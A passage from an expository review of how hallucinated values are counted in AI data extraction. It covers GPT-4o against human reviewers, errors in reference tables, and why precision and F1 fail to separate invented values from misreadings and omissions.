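- **Minor misclassification:** the answer gives a category next to the best one.

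The first three count as inaccuracies and the other two as insufficiencies. A factual lapse is closest to a hallucinated value, since the study defines hallucination as asserting content that is not in the source.

| | GPT-4o | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 48 (1.51%) | 139 (4.37%) |
| Insufficient answers | 135 (4.25%) | 146 (4.59%) |
| Factual lapses | 0 | at least 14 |

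The percentages are shares of all 3,179 answers. The exact number of human factual lapses is unclear because some entries combine them with misclassifications. In the clear cases, reviewers listed, for example, a country where the study did not take place or implications that the paper never discussed. GPT-4o's inaccuracies were different. It once mistook a page header for the title, and three times it answered that a paper gave no reason for using AI when the paper did.

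In 330 of the 769 disagreements, both answers were complete and justifiable. Another 253 involved a missing detail or a neighbouring category. Of the remaining 186, only the model's answer was inaccurate in 47 cases, only the human's in 138, and both in one.

The paper's abstract attributes 18.3 per cent of all pairs to "interpretive differences", which is the sum of the 330 and the 253. That figure is too high, because the 253 include answers that left something out. The 330 are the better measure of fields with two good answers, and they make up about 10 per cent of all pairs and 43 per cent of the disagreements.

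These cases were very unevenly distributed across the questions. Both answers were justifiable in 73 of 83 disagreements about the summary of results and in 63 of 75 about the study's implications. Unsurprisingly, two people summarising the same paper will pick different findings. The question about the SAMR scale produced the most disagreements, 97, but both answers were justifiable in only one of them. In the others, the researchers usually decided that one level fitted best and that somebody had chosen a different one, often just one step away. A question that needs judgement can therefore have one best answer that is hard to reach, although Long and colleagues note that one could also read the near misses as differences of interpretation.

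### Whether people would have agreed better

To find out how well people agree on these questions, two of the researchers answered five of them again for 30 of the papers. Their answers matched those of the original reviewers about as well as GPT-4o mini's combined answers from five runs did. People also had trouble with the same questions as the model. They agreed well on a paper's aims and results, but poorly on its reason for using AI and its SAMR level.

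The correlation between the two patterns was 0.99, but it was calculated from five questions. With 30 papers, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference between human and model agreement. Still, it shows that a human reference table would have been different if other people had made it, especially in the fields where the model scored worst.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini answer all 17 questions twice. Its two sets of answers differed most on the questions where they also differed from the reviewers' answers (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers suggest testing a form this way before anyone fills it in. If repeated answers to a question vary, the team can add definitions and run it again. If the answers then agree, the wording was the problem. If they still vary, the question may have several answers. Answers can also vary because the model is guessing, so somebody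 still has to check whether the paper supports them.

### How far the result can be trusted

The finding that GPT-4o made no factual lapses is striking, and there are several reasons for caution.

The researchers checked only the disagreements. In the other 2,410 pairs, the model and the reviewer may have made the same mistake, so the model's inaccuracy rate is at least 1.51 per cent. The finding of zero factual lapses is less affected, because a made-up answer would rarely match a human answer by chance.

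The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to help compare the answers with the papers. GPT-5-mini comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so it may miss the kinds of error that GPT-4o makes. The researchers had also applied for a patent on the extraction software they were testing.

The count of zero hallucinations also depends on how the researchers coded errors. GPT-4o gave two wrong answers about whether a study used natural language processing, and the researchers coded both as misclassifications. If GPT-4o answered "yes" for a study that did not use it, that answer is a hallucination under the broad rule. So is an answer that called a Bayesian model a deep neural network.

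The comparison with human reviewers is even weaker. The researchers rewrote the prompts until agreement with the published table stopped improving, then tested the model on that same table. The model therefore worked from definitions tuned to the task, which the original reviewers may not have had. In 28 of the 139 human inaccuracies, reviewers named the wrong medical specialty or listed several when the paper focused on one. In some of these cases, they may have understood the question differently.

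GPT-5 agreed with the published table better than the human re-extractors did on the reason for using AI and the SAMR level. When the researchers asked whether it knew the review, it described the review in detail. They concluded that the table was probably in GPT-5's training data and excluded the model from further analysis. GPT-4o did not show the same signs, but asking a model about a paper is a weak test of whether it was trained on that paper. GPT-5-mini, the checker, also belongs to the same family as the excluded model.

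Long and colleagues also argue that hallucinations would have been spread evenly over the questions, whereas the disagreements were concentrated in a few. This is not convincing, because made-up values may cluster too, especially on questions that the papers often don't answer. The direct comparison with the papers is better evidence that a large share of the mismatches in this review were not inventions. It does not establish that GPT-4o never invents values, or that it is three times as accurate as a careful person.

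### True values that the reference table lacks

A model can also report something real that the makers of the reference table left out, sometimes on purpose. For *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected published experiments on cold spraying, which builds up or repairs metal parts by firing powder at them at supersonic speed. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, on 20 papers chosen at random from those their automatic checks had not flagged as risky. The model extracted 77 experiments, of which 69 matched the hand-made reference, so precision was 89.6 per cent.

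That leaves eight false positives. One paper reported strength and hardness for each of six experiments, and the model listed the two measurements separately, as twelve experiments. It also took two strength values from another paper's summary of somebody else's earlier work, although the project's rules excluded results that were not new. The six surplus records and these two values would account for all eight false positives, and none of them is invented.

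The form also had catch-all fields, such as one for aspects of the powder's shape that did not fit elsewhere. The model often filled these with information it had already entered in another field, while people left them blank. An evaluator using the empty-cell rule would count such entries as hallucinations, although the information comes from the paper.

The problem grows when the model also chooses the columns. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) built arXiv2Table, a benchmark of 1,957 reference tables covering 7,158 papers, in which models compile comparison tables for computer science literature reviews. To measure precision, a language model turns the contents of the generated table into yes-or-no questions. A model then answers them from the reference table, with "no" as the answer when the information is missing. Wang, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that "novel content beyond gold is not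 credited", where "gold" means the reference table.

A correct and useful column that the original authors did not think of therefore lowers precision as much as a column of invented values. With GPT-4o, the best version of the researchers' own method without extra reasoning prompts reached a precision of 46.1 per cent for single values. As a last step, this method checks every filled cell against the paper and replaces unsupported values with "N/A". Such checks are imperfect, but most of the other 54 per cent were probably not made up, although the precision score cannot show how many were.

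### Looking up unmatched values in a second source

An evaluator can look for true values missing from the reference table by checking each unmatched value against a second source. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Moses Boudourides did this for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The reference was Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and the second source was DBpedia, a database built largely from Wikipedia.

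GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, received the philosophers' names in batches of 20. It had to give each one's dates of birth and death, place of birth, citizenship, influences and field of work, and leave unknown fields empty. It answered from memory, with no document to read, so its errors cannot be misreadings. The results are evidence of what it remembers and when it guesses, but weak evidence of how it would fill a table from a source.

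The program compares each value with the Wikidata entry for the same person and field, and looks up every false positive in DBpedia. A value that DBpedia confirms counts as extra knowledge, and a value found in neither database counts as a hallucination. This splits the false positives in two:

FP = FP(extra) + FP(hallucinated)

Hallucination rate = FP(hallucinated) / (TP + FP)

The denominator is all the values the model generated. An earlier version of the analysis divided by the unmatched values alone, which gave 93.8 to 99.1 per cent.

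The paper uses the birth date of the German philosopher Kuno Fischer as an example. Wikidata gives 1824-07-23 and the model gave 1824-04-22. The program splits each date into year, month and day and accepts a match if at least 60 per cent of the parts agree. Here only the year agrees, or 33 per cent, so the mismatch counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The program then searches DBpedia for 1824-04-22 and counts the date as a hallucination only if that search fails. Boudourides kept the totals of the DBpedia searches but not the individual results, so nobody can tell from the stored data whether the search found Fischer's date.

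Fischer's entry also leaves the influences field empty, but the model named Hegel and Kant. Both are false positives, like the funder in the invented trial.

The results by field were as follows. The counts confirmed by DBpedia follow from the other columns.

| Field | Values generated | Precision | Confirmed by DBpedia | In neither source | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1,085 | 25.8% | 10 | 795 | 73.3% |
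| Date of death | 1,076 | 26.2% | 7 | 787 | 73.1% |
| Place of birth | 1,134 | 14.4% | 60 | 911 | 80.3% |
| Citizenship | 1,204 | 58.5% | 13 | 487 | 40.4% |
| Influences | 424 | 9.2% | 5 | 380 | 89.6% |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 18.5% | about 23 | 1,550 | 80.3% |

DBpedia confirmed only about 120 of some 5,000 unmatched values, or just over 2 per cent, so the hallucination rate is almost the same as 1 − precision. The model may have been wrong nearly every time, or DBpedia may be missing the same facts that Wikidata is missing. The right explanation probably differs between fields.

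A person has one date of birth, so a date that contradicts Wikidata is most likely wrong. If anything, the matching rule was lenient, because it accepted dates with the right year and month but the wrong day. When Boudourides required exact matches, F1 for dates of birth fell from 0.214 to 0.150. But the rule scored Fischer's date, which has the correct year, the same as a date from the wrong century.

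A philosopher can have many influences, and no database lists them all. Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, while the model answered Franz Brentano. Stumpf studied under Brentano, so the answer is very probably true, but it counts as a hallucination unless DBpedia records the connection. The 73 per cent for dates is therefore better evidence of invention than the 90 per cent for influences.

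### When there is no second source

Boudourides ran the same model on 50 publications about COVID-19, using records from the bibliographic database Dimensions as the reference. He reports precision and F1 for these but no hallucination rate, because he had no second source to check the unmatched values against.

Only 2 of the 245 research areas that the model named matched the database. The prompt did not list the permitted labels, so a reasonable description of a paper's subject could fail to match, and calling the other 243 hallucinations would have been unjustified.

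Another field, the DOI, could be checked. A DOI is a unique identifier for a publication, and anyone can enter one at doi.org to see where it leads. None of the 12 DOIs the model supplied was correct. Eight led nowhere, and four led to other publications. At least the eight that led nowhere look invented, since the registry of DOIs is close to complete.

The study also compared a model's version of Roget's *Thesaurus* with the 1911 edition. Under the heading "Brown", the model listed "hazel" and "mahogany", which are not in the 1911 entry. Overall, 71.4 per cent of the entries in the model's version had no counterpart in the book. Boudourides calls these entries "source-nonmatched" and does not treat them as false.

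When the model fills a table from a document, a second source can show that a value is true, but not that the document supports it. If a public register confirmed that industry had funded the invented trial, this method would classify "industry" as extra knowledge, although it is a hallucination under all four rules. For a structured summary, it is most useful to look up an unmatched value in the document first and, if the document doesn't support it, then use an outside database to check whether it is true.

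### Errors in the reference table

A value that contradicts the reference table may still be right. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, noticed that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the reference answers, so they examined public benchmarks for this kind of task. They report a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent reference answers in every benchmark they reviewed. Their examples include the following.

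| Source text | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A message mentions an "examination date, 18/01/1960" | Date of birth: 18/01/1960. Date: not present | The date is that of an examination |
| A lease runs for five years from late 2012 | End date: "five years" | This is a duration |
| A lease names the tenant in an annex | Tenant: the clause that refers to the annex | The company's name is missing |
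| One sentence mentions Louisiana and Oklahoma, another Austin, Texas | The first two are "geopolitical entities", the others "locations" | US states receive different labels |
| Two companies each buy another firm's assets | "Assets" is a financial entity in one sentence only | Equivalent sentences receive different labels |

A model that reads the message correctly enters the examination date, 18/01/1960, as an ordinary date and leaves the date of birth empty. The scoring program then records a false positive and a false negative. Under the empty-cell rule, the correct date also counts as a hallucination. A model that makes the same mistake as the reference scores full marks.

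Another lease states a term of five years from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014. Five years from that start date would end on December 31, 2013, which is the end date on the lease's registration certificate. A careful reader could defend either date, but the reference table records only 2014.

Goh and Mueller give no overall error rate, so their audit shows that such mistakes exist but not how much they distort published scores. They work for Cleanlab, which develops error-detection tools, and the same paper presents one of those tools and a new benchmark. But readers can check the quoted examples, and most are hard to dispute.

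Models still make errors when the reference answers are clean. On the new benchmark, GPT-5 got 94.9 per cent of fields right in financial texts and 76.7 per cent in insurance claims. In one claim that mentioned no insured object, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini entered an object with the identifier "OBJ-000001", which is a hallucinated value under all four rules.

### How often people make extraction errors

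People who make reference tables for systematic reviews also make mistakes, and researchers studied these mistakes long before language models could do the work. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six such studies.

One team compared its own review with two others that covered the same eight trials, and counted every deviation from its own figures as an error. The error rates ran from 8 to 42 per cent, depending on the review and the outcome. They were highest for selection, such as the choice of outcome measure or time point, and were between 8 and 17 per cent for inaccurate values. Choices of measure are often matters of interpretation, so the 42 per cent rate reflects unclear fields as much as careless copying.

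In another of the studies, reviewers' experience made little difference, with a median error rate between 24 and 26 per cent for those with minimal, moderate and substantial experience. Somewhat more than half of the errors were inaccurate values, and the rest were omissions. A third study found errors in half of the reviews that a statistician checked. About 23 per cent of these errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error. The errors changed the combined results, but the study reported that they changed none of the reviews' conclusions.

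Having two people extract the data independently produced fewer errors than having one person extract and another verify, but it took 49 minutes longer on average. A reference table made by two independent extractors is more trustworthy than one person's work, though it will still contain mistakes.

Some widely quoted error rates are higher because they count reviews with any error rather than individual wrong values. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (2026) cites a study of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events, in which 85.1 per cent of the reviews and 66.8 per cent of the meta-analyses (pooled calculations) contained at least one extraction error. These figures are compatible with a low error rate per value. If reviewers got 1 per cent of values wrong, and errors occurred independently, a review with 100 values would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at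 least one error (1 − 0.99^100).

Even a modest error rate in the reference matters once a model is good. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reference values are wrong, that the model's errors are independent of them, and that two wrong values never match. The share of mismatches caused by the reference alone then depends heavily on the model:

| Model's true error rate | Model right, reference wrong | Model wrong | All mismatches | Share in which the model is right |
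|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 71% |

An evaluator who blames every mismatch on the model is mostly right about the weaker model but mostly wrong about the stronger one. A reference table that was accurate enough for testing models from 2023 may therefore be too inaccurate for testing current ones.

### Finding out which side is wrong

Even when two people extract the same data independently, the definition of a field can remain unclear. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026), two trained evaluators worked independently and an expert resolved their disagreements. This process led to corrections in roughly a third of the audited labels for data sharing, mainly because of different ideas of what counts as sharing data rather than oversights. A model could have correctly disagreed with many of those labels before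 the definition was settled.

The only way to decide such cases is to return to the source. Oami and colleagues corrected their reference from the original papers whenever they found a human error in it. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares AI-assisted transcription of old directories of doctors with manual data entry. For the 1921 edition, the two versions disagreed on 1,893 years of birth, but in 1,798 of these cases (95 per cent) the program had failed to link the doctor's entry to one in the other version. Only the remaining 95 involved two different years. For the year of graduation, missing entries explained 1,958 of 3,031 disagreements (65 per cent). The stored data do not show whether the extraction or the manual transcription was at fault, so an evaluator has to check the scanned pages.

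## What precision and F1 show about hallucinated values

Precision treats every mismatch alike, so it can't show which of a model's wrong values are hallucinated. F1 also penalises errors unequally, and its lightest penalty is for a value invented for an unanswerable field.

### What each kind of error costs

In the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the denominator equals the number of values in the model's table (TP + FP) plus the number in the reference table (TP + FN). Take a form with ten fields, of which eight are answerable and two unanswerable. A perfect table has eight true positives and an F1 of 16/16 = 1. A single error has the following effect:

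| Error | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| One misread value | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| One omission | 7 | 0 | 1 | 14/15 = 0.933 |
| One value invented for an unanswerable field | 8 | 1 | 0 | 16/17 = 0.941 |

Under the usual convention, a misreading counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. An omission counts as one error, as does a value invented for an unanswerable field. The omission lowers F1 slightly more than the invented value because it also removes a true positive.

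An invented value in a field that has an answer, such as the age of 45 in the hypothetical trial, receives the same penalty as a misreading. The penalty depends on whether the reference table has a value for the field, not on how the error arose.

Guessing can also raise F1. Suppose a model could fill an empty cell with a value that has probability p of matching the reference. Filling the cell always adds 1 to the denominator and adds 2p to the numerator on average, so expected F1 rises whenever p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.75, a guess raises expected F1 if it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. A developer who tunes a system for F1 may therefore end up with one that enters values more likely to be wrong than right.

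### Three systems and ten fields

Three systems fill in the same ten-field form:

| System | Eight answerable fields | Two unanswerable fields | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 correct, 2 misread | both empty | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 6 correct, 2 omitted | both invented | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 8 correct | both invented | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

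Systems A and B have the same precision, recall and F1, although A invented no values and B invented one at every opportunity. System C invented values as often as B but scores much higher than A.

C's higher score may be fair, but it isn't evidence about hallucination. C found all eight real answers, so someone who needs only those fields should prefer it. But someone who wants to know which trials failed to report their funding would be better off with A.

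Precision sets an upper limit on the hallucination rate. If the reference table is correct and complete, a hallucinated value will match it only by a lucky guess, so the share of the model's values that are hallucinated is at most about 1 − precision. This limit is 25 per cent for both A and B. B's hallucination rate reaches the limit, while A's is zero because all of A's errors were misread values.

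Other scoring conventions change the comparison:

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, usual convention | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| F1, wrong value counts as FP only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| F1, shared blanks count as TP | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, with correct blanks counted | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under the second rule, which Vieira-Vieira and colleagues use, a misreading lowers the score only as much as an omission does. A then scores higher than B, but only because B omitted two values. The penalty for B's invented values doesn't change. Counting shared blanks as true positives gives A some credit for its two empty cells, but A still scores below C, which loses its lead only when the measure is accuracy.

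### Credit for correctly empty cells

F1 does not count correctly empty cells, because the model entered no value there and should have found none. Accuracy is the number of correct cells, including correct blanks, divided by all cells. A misreading, an omission and an invention each count as one wrong cell, which is why A and C tie at 0.80. Accuracy separates A from B, but it doesn't distinguish A's two misreadings from C's inventions.

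Accuracy can also be misleading when a form has many unanswerable fields. If only 20 of 100 fields have an answer, an empty table has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0. A system that gets all 20 answers right but invents values for 10 of the other 80 fields has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.80, so F1 is more sensitive to invented values in this case.

Precision and F1 depend on the form's mix of answerable and unanswerable fields as well as on the model. Suppose a model answers every answerable field correctly and makes up a value for every unanswerable one. Its F1 is 0.99 on a form with 80 answerable and 2 unanswerable fields, and 0.67 on a form with 8 of each. Few people would suspect from the first score that the model made up a value for every unanswerable field.

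Some benchmarks use the name F1 for a score that does give credit for blanks. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Dots*, introduced AOE (Arranged and Organized Extraction), a set of 447 tables that models have to fill from several long documents. The documents are research papers, company reports, Chinese court judgments and medical case reports. Another language model, GPT-4o, compares each cell with the reference and gives it a score between 0 and 1. With S as the sum of these scores, the formulas are:

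Cell precision = S / cells in the model's table

Cell recall = S / cells in the reference table

Cell F1 is the harmonic mean of cell precision and recall. AOE's scoring instructions give 1 if both cells are empty and 0 if only one is. A factually wrong value also gets 0. If the two tables have the same rows and columns, and the totals include empty cells, precision, recall and F1 all equal S divided by the number of cells. Systems A, B and C would then score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, the same as their accuracy. An F1 from AOE is therefore not comparable with one from a benchmark that ignores shared blanks.

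AOE's scoring is more lenient towards invented items in a list. An incomplete list scores 0.8 times the share of reference items that it contains. In one example, the reference lists articles 14, 39 and 40 of a law, and the model gives articles 14 and 45. The score is 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.27. Including article 45 did not lower the score, because article 14 alone would also have scored 0.27.

### What a low F1 can consist of

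The best of the twelve models tested on AOE, Seed-2.0-Pro, reached a cell F1 of 42.7 per cent. The others included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. A cell F1 below 50 per cent does not mean that a model made up more than half of its values.

Much of the shortfall came from cells that the models never filled or that the scoring program could not match. The models recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the rows but covered only 45 to 56 per cent of the reference cells. Among the cells they filled, scores were 81 to 96 per cent for numbers copied directly from the documents and 15 to 30 per cent for written summaries. A low score for a summary often means that it left something out or emphasised different points.

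Some models also did not receive all of the source. In the financial tables, 19 per cent of the reference values first appear after the first 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the test cut off the input for seven of the twelve models at roughly that point. A model that never received a value is right to leave its cell empty, but the empty cell counts as an omission.

Zhong and colleagues also asked a graduate student with access to online search to fill 16 of the tables. The student scored 92.9 per cent on the financial tables and 85.8 per cent on the legal ones, but only 34.0 per cent on the medical ones, a field in which they lacked expertise. The low medical score does not mean that the student invented two thirds of those values.

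F1 can be zero even when a table contains no invented values. For one medical table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received no list of columns and chose its own. It listed individual patients with their age, sex and diagnosis, and the researchers judged all of this factually correct. The reference table grouped the patients, and only two of its five columns had a counterpart in the model's table. The cell F1 was 0, and it rose to 0.64 when the researchers specified the columns.

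In another medical table, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the right rows and columns but filled two patients' rows with details of a third. It gave both patients' ages as 34, the third patient's age, when one was 41 and the other 25. Some cells still matched the reference because the patients had the same sex or treatment as the third, so the score of 0.61 includes credit for values taken from the wrong patient.

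These errors are hard to classify even when the source is available. For one of the two patients, the reference table has "N/A" for whether the patient improved, but the model entered "Yes". This is a hallucination under the empty-cell rule, although the value probably came from the other patient. Each patient had a separate case report, so whether it is also a hallucination under the absence rule depends on whether "the source" means that patient's report or the whole set. Cell F1 scores the "Yes" as 0 either way.

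### Splitting the score into more categories

Deng and colleagues tried to make precision more informative. In their evaluation framework, a language model checks each generated cell against the reference table and, if the reference has no corresponding information, against the source text. The source check can keep a true value from being counted as an error just because the reference omits it. Precision is one minus the share of cells that conflict.

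The criterion, whether a cell "conflicts" with the reference or the text, is less clear for invented values. If a trial report doesn't mention its funder, the entry "industry" doesn't conflict with anything in the report. The judging model may still mark the entry as wrong, because its instructions also include deducting for incorrect information, but the wording doesn't settle whether it should.

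Their recall measure covers missing and incorrect cells, and they call the harmonic mean of precision and recall "faithfulness". The name can mislead because a table with no wrong values scores only 67 if half of the reference values are missing (precision 100, recall 50). A table with one third of its values wrong can get the same score. The main results give only the combined score, so readers can't tell which kind of table a model produced.

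When language models judged tables, DeepSeek-R1's precision scores typically differed from human scores by about 9 points out of 100, and GPT-4o's by about 15. If the true precision of the model being judged is around 90, about 10% of its values are wrong, so DeepSeek-R1's typical error is nearly as large as the share of wrong values it is supposed to measure.

Another approach is to report the kinds of mismatch separately. Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *TabXEval*, match up the rows and columns of two tables and then sort the differences into missing, extra and partial. "Partial" covers cells that both tables fill with different content. Each difference adds to an error score:

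Contribution = weight for the kind of error × weight for a row, column or cell × share affected

For partial differences, the program also multiplies by a factor for the size of the discrepancy. In the paper's example, the reference is a table of films with five rows and five columns. The other table lacks one row, has an extra column for directors and contains a release date that is off by two days.

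| Difference | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing row | 1 × 0.9 × 1/5 | 0.18 |
| Extra column | 0.9 × 1 × 1/5 | 0.18 |
| Wrong date | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/25 × 0.36 | about 0.01 |
| **Total** | | **about 0.37** |

This breakdown is more useful than a single F1 because it separates omissions from additions, but it doesn't show whether an addition was invented. The column of directors adds 0.18 whether the model copied the names from the source or made them up, because the program doesn't check the source. A user who worries about inventions can raise the weight for extra information, but this also raises the penalty for unlisted true values.

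Invented values can also be classed as "partial". One of the altered tables used to test the method lists greyhound races, with the names of all five dogs replaced by made-up ones, such as "Nova Eclipse" for "Lemon Clover". If the program matches the rows by race distance, it puts these names in the same category as spelling mistakes.

Pancholi and colleagues report that their score agreed with human rankings better than the alternatives did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.30 for the next best. But the judges ranked the tables by similarity to the reference, so the result does not show how well the score detects values with no basis in a source.

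### Using one minus precision as a hallucination rate

An evaluator could also call every unmatched value a hallucination. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) did this for summaries of several documents in *From Single to Multi*. They asked five models for a bullet-point list of the information on a given topic in two to ten news articles or conversations. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, so the results are now of historical interest.

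Their hallucination rate is the share of a summary's bullet points that match no item in a reference list, averaged over all summaries. For each summary, this share is 1 − precision.

This choice is reasonable because it needs only a reference list and a program to compare the model's output with it, so nobody has to read long documents. The researchers could test each model on 500 sets of documents for every set size and both types of text, which would have been impractical by hand. Their reference list was also unusually complete, because the dataset's creators wrote it first and then generated the documents from it. A bullet point that matches nothing on this list is therefore more suspicious than a value missing from an ordinary reference table.

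The rates were high, averaging up to 45 per cent for news and 75 per cent for conversations. The researchers then examined more than 700 bullet points by hand, all from summaries of two documents, and sorted the errors into four types:

- **Pedantic:** correct but uninformative, such as a restatement of the topic or a closing remark.
- **Instruction inconsistency:** off-topic, repetitive or otherwise contrary to the instructions.
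- **Context inconsistency:** a subtle distortion, such as turning one person's opinion into a general claim.
- **Fabrication:** contradicted or unsupported by the documents.

One bullet point could belong to several error types. In the news summaries, fabrications made up 0 to 9 per cent of each model's errors. The published percentages correspond to about 9 fabrications among 443 errors, or 2 per cent. Context inconsistencies were more common, at 9 to 37 per cent, and some of these would also count as hallucinations under the broad rule. Most errors were uninformative or off-topic statements that the documents supported.

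The difference is clearest in a version of the test where the models had to report only information that appeared in more than one document. The reference list left out everything that appeared only once, so a fact that a model accurately reported from a single article counted as a hallucination. The measured hallucination rate for news rose by about 10 percentage points. For most models, more than 70 per cent of the errors that the researchers checked by hand involved a failure to follow instructions.

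The rate also depends on what counts as a match. The judging model could label a bullet point as fully, partly or not covered by the reference, and the researchers accepted partial matches. They report that this choice makes a difference of less than 5 per cent for news but about 30 per cent for conversations, so the matching rule may explain much of the gap between the two types of text.

Belem and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce "false hallucination", mostly when a model merges two ideas into one bullet point. "Unmatched rate" would be a more accurate name. Reporting the measure as a hallucination rate adds no information beyond precision and suggests a cause that the researchers did not find in most of the cases they checked by hand.

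A separate test in the same study comes closer to measuring invention. The researchers took 250 sets of documents, asked for a summary of each on a related topic that the documents did not discuss, and told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44 per cent, which is equivalent to filling an unanswerable field. F1 cannot measure this because an empty reference list allows no true positives and leaves recall undefined. The researchers instead counted how often each model correctly declined to answer, which F1 ignores. A summary on an absent topic may consist of real information about something else, so these figures show failures to leave the answer empty, not necessarily fabrications.

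### High precision with low recall

Models that extract data for medical reviews often have high precision and low recall. This pattern does not necessarily mean that they rarely hallucinate. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found it in April 2025 tests of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The tests used 58 clinical trials from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics.

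Recall for statistical results, such as means and confidence intervals, ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and prompt. Precision was much higher. With prompts written for each medical topic, it was between 81 and 92 per cent for these results. The errors across all fields and methods were as follows:

| Error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 19,470 | 87.8% |
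| Incorrect value | 2,296 | 10.3% |
| Too general | 267 | 1.2% |
| Incorrect unit | 163 | 0.7% |

This is strong evidence that omission was these models' main weakness. Based on the precision figures, at most about 8 to 19 per cent of the statistical values that the models entered with the tailored prompts can be hallucinated, if the reference values are right.

The study can't show how far below that limit the real rate was. Li and colleagues counted every wrong value as "hallucinated", which they defined as not present or justifiable in the original text. But Gemini, which assigned the labels, was given only the extracted value and the reference value, so it could not check whether a wrong value appeared somewhere in the trial report. Two human reviewers labelled 900 fields to test the method, and Gemini's labels matched theirs in 96 per cent of cases. The reviewers also compared the values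 with the reference, so this agreement confirms that the values were wrong but doesn't show where they came from.

The examples look more like misreadings than inventions. One model gave the size of the control group as 32 when it was 17. In another error, a model gave the share of men in the whole trial as 10 per cent, where the reference had 5 per cent for the treatment group. No category separates out values entered for unanswerable fields, so the results can't show how often the models invented a value when the cell should have been empty.

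The share of errors is also a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates, because it depends on the number of omissions. Wrong values of all kinds made up 12 per cent of the errors. If the models had omitted half as many values and made the same number of other mistakes, that share would have been 22 per cent.

Better recall can even bring more wrong values into a table. The tailored prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision by only 0.8 points. Suppose that a set of trials has 100 values to extract and precision stays at 90 per cent:

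| | Right values | Wrong values | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Better prompt | 63 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Original prompt, all wrong values removed | 45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The better prompt raises F1 by 0.14, although the table contains two more wrong values. Removing every wrong value from the original table, including any hallucinated ones, raises F1 by only 0.02. When recall is this low, F1 mostly measures omissions, so eliminating hallucinated values would barely change it.

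## How experts label errors and how far they agree

Someone has to examine a model's wrong values and label which ones are hallucinated, and this is usually a subject expert, such as a doctor or an experienced systematic reviewer. Two experts may still label the same cell differently, in which case a study's hallucination count depends partly on who did the labelling. A labelling protocol is a fixed series of steps that reduces this dependence and measures how much remains.

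### Choosing the unit

Raters have to know whether a label applies to a cell, a single claim or the whole table. For structured summaries the cell is the natural unit, because the form already divides the content into cells. The whole-table label "contains a hallucination" doesn't distinguish a table with one made-up value from a table with twenty, and the share of tables that receive it rises with table size. If 1 per cent of cells hold a hallucinated value, independently of each other, about 40 per cent of 50-cell tables will contain at least one.

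Some cells hold a paragraph, such as a trial's eligibility criteria, in which one claim may be invented while the rest are right. Raters then need a rule for splitting the text into claims. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, reworked a set of news summaries in which earlier annotators had explained the errors. One summary gave the first names of two footballers, although the article gave only their surnames. The earlier annotators had recorded this as one error, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted two. They could use only about a quarter of the earlier explanations unchanged.

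Splitting a summary into claims can also cause one mistake to be counted several times. If the summary names Amazon where the article names Philips, the claims that Amazon sold a lot and that the police investigated Amazon are both wrong for the same reason.

### Giving raters the source

Raters need the reference table to find the values that differ from it, and they also need the source to work out why those values differ. In the invented trial, a rater with only the reference table can tell that 59 patients should have been 61, but not that 59 is the size of the placebo arm. For the same reason, the labels in the study by Li and colleagues could not show which wrong values were hallucinated.

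Raters who have only the source must look for every error themselves, and they overlook many. Peisakhovsky and colleagues checked their summaries a second time with a language model, which proposed errors for people to accept or reject. The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. The second check found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged consistent with the article. Some of the increase may come from people accepting doubtful suggestions, although the team dropped 181 summaries in which they could not decide. Dropping these summaries makes a cleaner test set, but people reviewing a real table have to judge the hard cells too.

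### Training raters on borderline cases

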